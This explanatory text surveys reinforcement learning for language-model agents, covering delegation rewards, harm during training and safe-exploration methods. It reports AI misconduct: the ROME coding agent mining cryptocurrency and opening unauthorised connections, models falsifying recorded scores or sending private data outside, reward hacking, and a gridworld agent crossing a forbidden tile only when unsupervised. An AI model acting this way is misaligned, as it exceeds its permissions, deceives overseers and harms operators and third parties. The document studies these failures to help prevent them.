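| What the orchestrator does | Result only | With launch reward | With launch and finish rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
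| Divides the task properly | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Launches sub-agents that never finish, works alone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gives sub-agents trivial jobs, works alone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If the reward depends only on the result, the orchestrator has no reason to practise delegation. With the launch reward alone, it earns the most by launching useless sub-agents. With the finish reward, proper delegation earns more than launching sub-agents that never finish, but in this example trivial jobs still earn the most.

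The developers therefore reduce both weights to zero over the course of training, which leaves only the first column. If practice has raised the success rate of proper delegation from 40% to 70%, it earns the highest reward without any bonus. If delegation has not become better than working alone, the reward no longer encourages it.

Two other choices encourage useful delegation. The training tasks include searches and document collections too large for one agent to finish within its step limit, although the prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. The developers also measure time in *critical steps*, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If three sub-agents take 10 steps each and the orchestrator takes one, the total is 11 critical steps. If the same 30 sub-agent steps are split 28, 1 and 1, the total is 29. Adding twenty idle sub-agents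 would change neither total, so this measure neither rewards nor penalises the wasted computation.

### Why the sub-agents do not learn

Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their output as part of its environment. The developers say they chose this setup because training everything together was unstable and because the final result is a poor measure of each sub-agent's work. The final answer can be correct despite a sub-agent's mistake, or wrong even when most of them did good work.

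Freezing the sub-agents also prevents them from learning to free-ride. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among the recurring failures of multi-agent LLM systems. Under a shared reward, an agent that contributes almost nothing gets as much credit as the rest.

Freezing the sub-agents prevents training from making them either more reckless or more careful. If a sub-agent deletes a file and the designer penalises this, the penalty trains only the orchestrator, which can learn to delegate differently.

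### Results of delegation

Using sub-agents raised Kimi K2.5's score from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts. With sub-agents, the model reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

Part of the gain on BrowseComp probably comes from more room for text, since each sub-agent keeps its own working history. A single agent that cleared its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, much closer to the result with sub-agents. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the launch and finish rewards.

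An outside test suggests that the model's parallel work is not always efficient. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared language models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer but saved at least as much time by working in parallel. Kimi K2.5's inefficiency could be left over from the early reward for launching sub-agents, or the model may be worse at dividing tasks into parts of equal length.

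### Familiar methods and empty variety

In serial collapse, as with exploration in the treasure rooms, rewarding only the outcome makes the model try an unfamiliar method less often before it has learned to use it. The problem is hard to notice because methods the model has stopped trying don't appear in the results.

Padding, such as gibberish or idle sub-agents, is easier to see, but a reward for variety or parallelism can encourage it. The strength of this incentive depends on how the designer combines that reward with the reward for success. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) adds the two, so making enough parallel calls can earn half as much reward as a correct answer, even when the final answer is wrong. *Parason* (2026), which trains a model to split its reasoning into parallel branches, gives wrong answers a negative base reward. Correct answers can earn extra reward for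 speed, measured along the longest chain of branches, and for the share of the text that the model writes in parallel branches. Extra branches can therefore still increase the reward for a correct answer, even if they make it no faster.

Poly-EPO multiplies success by variety, so a set of attempts with no success earns nothing for variety, but it never phases out the reward for variety. With two methods, of which only one works, its score is highest when the model uses the working method about 79% of the time. Kimi K2.5 avoids this lasting loss of success by phasing out its extra rewards. However, those rewards could end before the model has learned to benefit from the new behaviour, as may have happened with the temporary exploration bonus in the treasure rooms.

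## Harmful behaviour recorded during training

Language models have already misused real computers during training.

### Cryptocurrency mining by a coding agent

ROME is an open, 30-billion-parameter coding agent built by teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how ROME practised software tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain the effects of an agent's actions. During some training rollouts, the agent used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened an unauthorised connection from a cloud server to an outside address, which could have let outsiders get around the firewall.

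The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than the training curves. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had initiated these actions.

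No prompt had asked for mining or outside connections, and the tasks did not require them. The team calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That term suggests the agent was pursuing some other goal, but the team reports no test of this explanation, such as checking whether the model behaved the same way before reinforcement learning. The team also does not report the share of rollouts affected.

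ROME earned a positive reward only when its work passed every unit test. If a rollout mined cryptocurrency and still passed, it lost no reward, and the update would have reinforced the mining along with the useful steps. Summing the returns or taking their maximum would not have discouraged the mining, because the returns did not include the harm. The team did not compare reward schemes, so the case is evidence of harm during training but not of harm caused by reward sharing.

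In response, the team sorted the problems in its logs into unsafe actions, disregard for limits set by people, and behaviour that is hard to audit. It then built tasks with hidden security traps, such as a chance to modify protected system files, and added examples of safe solutions to the training data. The team also tightened the model's restrictions, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

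OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a 2026 training run in which unauthorised behaviour became more common. However, the models broke into another company's systems during evaluations, not training.

### Harmful code in short training runs

These incidents came to light by accident or in later investigations. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Half*, instead set up situations in which a model might do harm during training. They looked for harmful acts that the reward did not ask for, and sorted them into ten categories:

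- Six involve files: tampering with recorded results, data, settings, source code, saved models, or logs and other supporting files.
- Three involve the system: overloading the processors, filling the disk, or exhausting the memory.
- One involves the network: sending private data to an outside server.

The models trained on ordinary programming problems, and their reward depended on whether their code passed its tests. Zhang and colleagues changed only the system prompt, the instructions that come before each problem. Of the 108 prompts they wrote, a third told the model outright to do something harmful, a third hinted at it, and a third only described a situation that might give the model a motive to cause harm. In one of these situations, a developer's career depended on an accuracy score stored in a file. Qwen3-14B wrote code for the programming problem, then added a command that replaced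 the score with the one the developer needed.

Each prompt had its own training run, which ended after 20 steps or as soon as the researchers' checks detected a harmful act. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one such act, averaged over the ten categories.

| Model | Instruction | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.2 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
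| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

When given only background information, the Qwen3 models without reasoning most often falsified their recorded accuracy or filled the disk, and almost never touched data, settings or source code. The models that reasoned before answering did less harm, apparently because they focused on the programming problem and ignored the system prompt.

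That protection disappeared when Zhang and colleagues put the same background information in a file for the model to find. With reasoning enabled, the rate rose from 3.3% to 84.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 5.8% to 69.2% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that agents are more easily influenced by what they find in their environment. But the file's name marked it as important, and the prompt included an instruction to consider everything the model found, so the increase may partly reflect obedience to those instructions.

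The scenarios are artificial, and Zhang and colleagues expect such behaviour to be sporadic in current practice. Their rates are also per training run, and a run can contain hundreds of rollouts.

### How rare harm adds up

If each rollout does harm with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful rollout among n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This is the formula for pass@k, except that it counts harmful rollouts instead of correct answers. If q is 1%, a group of 64 rollouts, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, includes at least one harmful rollout about 47% of the time.

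| Harm per rollout | 64 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a developer makes each rollout ten times less likely to cause an incident but runs ten times as many, the expected number of incidents stays the same. The software that managed ROME's sandboxes can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so an incident would probably occur even if only one rollout in ten thousand caused one.

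By the same arithmetic, the high rates of harmful runs that Zhang and colleagues reported do not mean that most rollouts were harmful. A full run of 20 steps with a batch size of 32 has at least 640 rollouts. If these were independent and equally risky, a harm rate of 0.21% per rollout, or about one in 470, would give a run a 74.4% chance of at least one harmful rollout. The actual rates varied between scenarios.

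Running the rollouts in parallel can increase the amount of harm, even though the chance of at least one harmful act stays the same. If 0.1% of rollouts are harmful, a batch of 10,000 simultaneous rollouts includes ten harmful ones on average. A developer who ran them one at a time and stopped at the first incident would have at most one. With parallel rollouts, the developer can't stop at the first incident unless something can interrupt the others in time.

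Rollouts from one policy share the same weights, so they are not fully independent and can all do harm on the same task. If one task in a hundred provokes harm in every rollout and the other tasks never do, a group of 64 rollouts on one task includes harm 1% of the time, but when it does, all 64 rollouts are harmful.

### When training reinforces the harm

These calculations keep q fixed, whereas training can raise or lower it. Zhang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B for 60 training steps in a scenario with instructions to send private data to an outside server. When the reward depended only on passing the programming tests, the share of harmful rollouts fell quickly and stayed low, but did not reach zero. The model tended to write the harmful code instead of a solution, so it failed the tests and training discouraged the harmful code. A more capable model that could do both in one program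 would not lose reward for the harmful code, so training would not discourage it in this way.

When the researchers added a second reward for following instructions, the share of harmful rollouts rose. This is unsurprising, because the second reward directly encouraged the harmful act. A judging model gave 10 points for following the hidden instruction while attempting the programming problem, 7 for only following the instruction, and 4 for a perfect solution without following it.

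Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied tasks in which nobody tells the model to do harm. They converted *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four rollouts. The prompt showed the grid and listed the four possible moves, but did not explain the goal, the rewards or the dangers. Each episode lasted up to 50 steps. The researchers used four tasks:

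- **Absent Supervisor.** A short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present.
- **Boat Race.** The agent should complete laps of a track, but gets its reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction.
- **Island Navigation.** The agent should reach a goal without stepping into water.
- **Distributional Shift.** The agent has to avoid lava, whose position changes between training and testing.

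In the first two tasks, a hidden score that is not used in training measures what the designer wanted. In the other two, the reward itself measures safety.

Training succeeded on Distributional Shift at every model size. In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models collected a reward of about 22 this way, with a hidden score near 0. An agent that completes laps can get a hidden score of almost 50.

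In Absent Supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10 in two of three training runs, and stalled in the third. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 before the researchers had to stop training for lack of computing power. Before training, the models' hidden scores were −50 or lower. Training raised them mainly by teaching the models to reach the goal at all.

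The gap between reward and hidden score roughly indicates how often the agents took the shortcut. In the original task, the penalty for crossing the tile is 30 points, and the supervisor is absent in about half of the episodes. An agent that always crosses when unsupervised therefore has a hidden score 15 points below its reward on average, which matches the gap for both models.

The larger model had probably also learned to behave differently under supervision. Reaching the goal is worth 50, so an agent that crossed the tile in every episode would lose an average of 15 points to the supervisor and earn less than 35. To earn 40, it would have to avoid the tile in most supervised episodes and cross it in unsupervised ones. The 7-billion-parameter model's reward of 25 is consistent with crossing the tile whether or not it was supervised.

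In Island Navigation, the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which the task was meant to teach them to avoid. Each step deducts 1 point and the water ends the episode, so an agent that wanders for 50 steps loses 50 points, while one that reaches the water in three steps loses only 3. One training run of the largest model found the goal and scored about 45, but others did not.

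### What exploration could and could not fix

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to a lack of exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding behaviour almost at once, GRPO reinforces it because it beats the more erratic rollouts in the group, and the models never discover the safe policy. They tried several remedies:

- **Finer credit assignment.** GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation, produced the same behaviour as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
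- **A prompt to explore.** This prompt encouraged the model to consider unvisited places and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe policy. The prompt delayed the unsafe policy without preventing it.
- **A longer memory.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference in Absent Supervisor.
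- **An entropy bonus.** A small bonus left the unsafe behaviour unchanged. A bonus ten times as large made the model's output incoherent.

Lack of exploration explains the failure in Island Navigation well, since reaching the goal earns far more than drowning, but it explains the other two failures less well. In Absent Supervisor, the safe route is longer, so it earns slightly less than the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent. Even an agent that had tried both routes thoroughly would then learn to take the shortcut. In Boat Race, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, completed laps without any training on the task and earned an average reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. As with RL2 and the closed doors, the problem was the objective, which better exploration cannot correct.

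Training can also favour harmful behaviour when the reward accounts for the harm. In the tasks of *TAP* (2026), an agent can act on a request directly or first check whether doing so is safe. Acting directly saves steps but causes harm in around 10% of episodes. On all three benchmarks, acting directly had the higher average reward, although harm occurred only when the agent acted directly. Untrained agents sometimes checked first, but during GRPO training these checks became rarer and the agents became less safe.

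### No direct test of reward sharing

None of these studies varied how parallel rollouts share their rewards, and no published experiment appears to have measured harm under different sharing schemes. Therefore, the claim that agents become more harmful when each receives the group's maximum reward, rather than its own reward or the sum, is a deduction.

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compares individual with shared rewards for a group of drones, but it reports success and speed, not damage. Both schemes led to high success rates on small grids, but drones with individual rewards needed fewer steps. Drones with shared rewards failed to learn on large grids.

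*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) examines harm under a shared reward. The team earns reward for completed tasks, so an agent that reports and stops an unsafe task reduces everyone's reward. Random audits that penalise silent agents can make reporting the best policy, but agents that have already learned to stay silent may not switch to it. When all agents shared one network and chose their actions independently, they did not reach the target level of reporting in any of 48 training runs. With the same audit budget, they reached it in all 48 runs when a single random draw set the action for every agent. The experiment changed how the agents acted together but kept the reward sharing the same.

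The choice between acting and checking in *TAP* would suit a direct test of how sharing rewards affects risk-taking. Suppose acting directly gets a reward of 1 when it is harmless and −1 when it does harm, which happens in 10% of episodes, while checking first always gets 0.7. If each rollout receives its own reward, acting directly averages 0.8, which is 0.1 more than checking. If eight rollouts with independent risks all receive the highest reward among them, a group that acts directly averages almost 1, and the advantage grows to 0.3. Sharing the maximum should therefore make agents stop checking sooner, unless other rollouts in the group already secure the high reward and leave the remaining agents with little reason to change.

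## Limiting harm while agents explore

Suppose four rollouts of the same task score 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the third one does harm. If the designer subtracts a penalty of 10 from the third score, the highest score is still 1, so the maximum scheme gives all four rollouts a reward of 1, including the harmful one.

The designer can instead apply the harm penalty after taking the maximum of the scores, rather than including it in each score. One rule subtracts the group's total penalty from the shared reward, while another subtracts each rollout's penalty only from the reward that rollout receives.

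| Rule | Harmful rollout | Successful rollout | Other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty inside the maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost subtracted from the maximum | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Cost charged to the rollout that caused it | −9 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody appears to have tested these rules in training, so this comparison is deduced from their definitions. An update might also include a second group with the same scores and no harm. If the penalty applies to the whole first group, that group receives −9 and the second receives +1, for an average of −4. Every rollout in the first group then gets an advantage of −5, including the successful one, and every rollout in the second gets +5, including three failures. If the penalty applies only to the harmful rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −8.75 and the other seven get +1.25 each.

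When rollouts cannot affect one another, penalizing only the harmful rollout and penalizing its whole group push the policy in the same direction on average, because rollouts are grouped at random. The group penalty only adds noise. It makes more sense when agents act in the same place. If one agent leaves a gas valve open and another lights a burner, penalizing only the second does not train the first to close the valve.

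Both rules require somebody to detect the harm, and individual charges also require tracing it to a rollout. ROME's developers could trace the harm only by matching firewall timestamps with their training records.

Under both rules, a policy that does harm can also score higher than a harmless one if its extra reward exceeds the penalty. With an individual penalty of 10 for each harmful rollout, a policy that always succeeds but does harm in 5% of rollouts averages 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A harmless policy that succeeds in 10% of rollouts averages only 0.34, the expected maximum reward across four rollouts.

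### A limit instead of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the fixed price with a limit. The environment returns a cost alongside the reward, and the designer sets the highest acceptable average cost per episode, d. The aim is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the policy's expected return and expected cost. The usual way of enforcing the limit is the *Lagrangian* method. It trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, and adjusts the multiplier λ after each batch:

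λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose d is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. If the first batch has an average cost of 45, λ rises to 0.2. If the next batch averages 35, it rises to 0.3, and if the third averages 20, it falls to 0.25. The price of harm keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to study safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They gave two reasons for setting a limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty. First, a designer who knows the acceptable level of harm still cannot calculate which penalty will produce it. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't keep harm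 within the limit during training. The Lagrangian method only partly solves the problem of harm during training, because it raises the penalty after the policy has exceeded the limit.

Ray and colleagues also built Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments with separate rewards and costs. According to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), it was meant to encourage algorithms that are safe while they learn, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any. The benchmark therefore measures average cost over training as well as the final policy's return and cost. The researchers were surprised to find that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update, did worse than the simpler Lagrangian methods.

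A successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), added tasks in which several agents each control some of the joints of one robot. In one, two agents share a simulated ant with a speed limit. Ordinary training reached a reward of about 4,260 at a cost of 894. The Lagrangian version cut the cost to 0, but the reward fell to 2,423. With a swimming robot, it cut the cost only from 102 to 60.

Critics object that someone still has to define the cost, and can make the same mistakes as in defining a reward. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human feedback, as they do rewards. They also expect costs to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

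### Separate costs in GRPO

GRPO rescales each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which complicates the use of a separate cost. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it matters whether a designer combines reward and cost before rescaling or rescales each one separately and then combines them.

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 10, 0 and 10, and the last one also does harm, which carries a penalty of 1. The reward and the penalty each have a weight of 0.5.

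| Rollout | Combined, then rescaled | Rescaled, then combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Reward 10 | +1.10 | +0.79 |
| Reward 0 | −1.00 | −0.21 |
| Reward 10, harmful | +0.89 | −0.37 |

In the middle column, the large differences in reward swamp the cost, and training reinforces the harmful rollout. With separate rescaling, training discourages it.

Girgis and colleagues tested both versions on a driving benchmark, using a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path. They set a target of 99% for each of three safety rules. The table shows the percentage of real-world test scenes in which the model obeyed each rule, and a percentage score for progress along the route.

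| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Right direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 |
| GRPO, violations set the reward to zero | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 |
| Constrained GRPO, rescaled first | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6 | 89.1 | 99.4 | 72.1 |

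Rescaling first brought the larger improvement in staying on the road, but no method met all three targets. In harder, synthetic scenes, the same model avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. The multipliers therefore reduced violations but did not enforce the limit.

In a small grid world with lava, the distortion made the agent more cautious. When Girgis and colleagues combined reward and cost before rescaling, violations stayed close to zero even though the multipliers were small. When they rescaled reward and cost separately, violations rose towards the permitted 1%. They count this as a success because the agent was using the violations it was allowed. A designer who sets a limit on harm should expect the agent to cause harm up to that limit whenever doing so brings more reward.

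Separate rescaling also provides no training signal against harm when all the rollouts in a group do equal harm, as could happen on a task that provokes harm in every rollout. Each rollout's cost then equals the group average, so the difference is zero however large the multiplier gets.

### Why an average limit does not protect the worst rollout

A policy can stay within an average limit and still cause serious harm occasionally. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. The average is 10, within a limit of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes average 100. If eight such rollouts run in parallel, there is a 57% chance that at least one has a cost of 100.

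Tetteh and Fleming measured this tail for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, running 100 episodes for each trained policy. In the worst tenth of episodes, costs were 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also had an average cost above the limit. On the one task where they tested CPO, its average cost of 19 was within the limit, but its worst episodes averaged 139. Its return was also only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods.

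Stricter training did not solve the problem in navigation. The researchers tried four approaches, including multipliers that respond to the worst recent episodes and networks that predict the worst costs from each state. As the penalties grew, the return on one task fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above 130. But on two running tasks with a speed limit, several methods brought the worst episodes within the limit and kept a high return. Even an ordinary Lagrangian method could do this if trained with a lower limit than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because of how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and successful. Such episodes were common in running but rare among densely packed hazards.

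Another approach limits the probability of a costly rollout. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an inequality that needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. For any level L above the mean,

P(cost ≥ L) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (L − μ)²)

In the example of 90 harmless and 10 costly episodes, μ is 10 and σ is 30. The inequality guarantees that at most 10% of rollouts cost 100 or more, which equals the true share. But it guarantees only that at most 80% cost 25 or more, when the true share is again 10%. A designer who enforces this bound may therefore have to make the policy far more cautious than necessary.

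When a certain kind of harm must not occur in any rollout, the designer can block the actions that would cause it. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which applies Constrained GRPO to language model agents in a clinical simulation, assigns zero probability to every action that is inadmissible in the current situation. The block applies to each rollout separately, but it covers only actions that someone has already identified as inadmissible.

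### Heavy penalties and timid agents

Penalties can make agents so cautious that they stop exploring. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to early experience, which has a lasting influence on what a network learns. An untrained agent fails often and collects many penalties. If it cannot yet tell dangerous situations from safe ones, it learns to expect a bad result everywhere.

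Mani and colleagues demonstrated this on Island Navigation, the task in which Çağatan and Zhao's language models learned to walk into the water. In Mani's version, entering the water brought a penalty and only the goal brought a reward. The agent saw a picture of the whole grid, and each episode used one of four layouts. After some early failures, the agent rated every action in every cell as poor. It then stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit ended the episode. A second agent also received the distance from its cell to the nearest water. It learned to give low ratings only to cells near the water, explored more of the island, and reached the goal.

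Agents do not usually receive such a distance, so Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it:

1. After each episode, the program labels every state with the number of steps the agent took from there before something unsafe happened. If nothing did, the label is a fixed maximum.
2. The network learns to predict these labels as probabilities. For a cell beside the water, most of the probability falls on one step, and for a cell further inland, on three.
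3. The agent receives the prediction as part of its observation, and an ordinary safe training method does the rest.

The prediction gives the agent information it can use to explore cautiously near a danger and more freely elsewhere, but it does not block any action. The network learns from many past versions of the policy, so its predictions depend less on the current policy's behavior.

The table compares CPO with and without these predictions. The failures and costs occurred during training, and the other figures describe performance at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

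| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Pens dropped | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
| | Total collision cost | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | Return | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |

Adding the predictions improved the return and reduced harm in all three tasks, though the driving success rate varied widely between runs. When Mani and colleagues gave safety a higher priority, all agents failed less often but performed worse. Those with predictions lost less performance for the same level of safety.

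The agents still had to fail thousands of times to learn to recognize failure. In the last task, their cost of 1.49 per 100 steps amounts to about 15 in a standard 1,000-step episode, above the limit of 10. Reusing the predictions can avoid some of this harm. A network trained on a button-pressing task helped a new agent learn the goal-reaching task faster and get within its limit sooner. Mani and colleagues also note that the network underestimates distant dangers, such as the far end of a long one-way track, and does not distinguish minor failures from severe ones.

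Safety predictions make agents less timid while still letting them receive every penalty. E-RL2 and the maximum scheme instead make agents bolder by leaving losses out of the training signal.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A cost covers only the harm that someone has thought to measure. A *reference penalty* needs no description of harm. It holds the policy close to a fixed earlier one, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, by maximising

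J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the earlier policy rarely did anything harmful, the new one loses reward by doing so often.

The penalty restrains both good and bad unfamiliar behaviour. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β). Suppose the reference policy uses a familiar method 99.8% of the time, a better new method 0.1% of the time and a harmful shortcut 0.1% of the time. The familiar method earns a reward of 0.5, while the other two earn 1 because the reward doesn't include the harm.

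| β | Familiar method | New method | Harmful shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% |

No value of β both allows the discovery and prevents the harm. If the reference already does harm regularly, the penalty also slows down attempts to train that behavior out.

Comparing action probabilities can also miss large changes in outcomes. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps along a ledge. At each step, the reference policy moves it towards or away from the edge with equal probability, while the new policy moves it towards the edge 60% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.02, but the share of rollouts that end at least 20 steps closer to the edge rises from about 3% to 54%.

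*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares the states and actions that the two policies visit. It studies *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the proxy, the reward used in training, while the outcome the designer wanted gets worse. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked a motorway entrance, which sped up the motorway traffic but left everyone on the ramp waiting indefinitely.

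They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the states the reference visits. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the reference, in standard deviations, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the visited states and actions differ from the reference's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true reward improves by at least 0.375. If χ² is 9 instead, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen.

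The table shows the true reward in four simulations under two penalties that both use χ² and differ only in what they compare. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength, and higher is better.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
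| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Small differences in action build up in the insulin task, as they do in the ledge example. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the reference policy, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. However, the advantage of comparing visits depends on what counts as a visit. In the traffic task, a penalty that compared states without actions reached only −2.18, worse than comparing action probabilities.

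The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

A later version of the approach trains against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments. Neither version guarantees anything in states that the reference policy never visits, because the assumed correlation does not cover them. Agents explore to reach such states, and some rewards, such as De Paola and colleagues' state-entropy reward, encourage them to do so.

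All these figures describe trained policies. The method needs rollouts from the new policy to estimate how far the visited states differ, so harm can occur before the penalty responds to it.

### Learning about dangers before acting

Leike and Reddy describe a way to learn about dangers without first encountering them. Their method, ReQueST, asks a person to judge behaviour that has happened only in a model. It begins with a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the result of each action. Developers train this network on existing data, such as random movements or safe demonstrations. The program then uses it to invent four kinds of behaviour:

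- Behaviour on which several reward predictors disagree, because a person's judgment adds the most information there.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would later exploit.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is likely to include dangers.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has judged before.

The person rates each step, and the reward predictors learn from the ratings. An agent acts in the real environment only once the person is satisfied, and it uses the dynamics model to plan ahead.

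In a small navigation task, ReQueST had a crash rate of 0% and reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts, while comparison methods crashed in most test attempts. In a racing game, the lowest-reward behaviour drove the imagined car straight onto the grass, so the predictors learned to avoid grass before any car left the road. Seeking novelty and danger does no harm in imagined rollouts, whereas a divergence loss can draw real rollouts towards dangerous actions.

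The person has to recognise the danger on sight, and the dynamics model has to predict it correctly. Leike and Reddy tested only simulated users in fairly simple environments, and acknowledge that good dynamics models are hard to obtain for complex visual environments. Collecting training data for the dynamics model can also do harm if it involves moving a real machine at random.

Agents can also learn what to avoid from people's existing preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) starts with comparisons by users who want a robot to go to different places but all avoid the same danger zone. The method turns these comparisons into a fixed set of skills, and a second policy learns a new task by choosing among them. The agent can explore different combinations of skills, but its basic movements stay within what the users preferred. In six simulated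 environments, the method reduced safety costs by about 97% compared with training on the task reward alone, and it achieved a similar reward to methods that received explicit safety information.

### What simulators and sandboxes can replace

A training scheme that ignores losses harms nobody in a simulator, but the trained policy may still ignore losses in the real world. Norman and Clune warned that First-Explore could be unsafe there. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be inadequate especially where AI systems deal with people or very complex systems. They raised safety concerns about uses such as managing power grids, answering questions about medical emergencies, and recommending content, which could expose users to psychologically harmful or extremist material. A simulator for question answering or recommendations would have to predict how people react.

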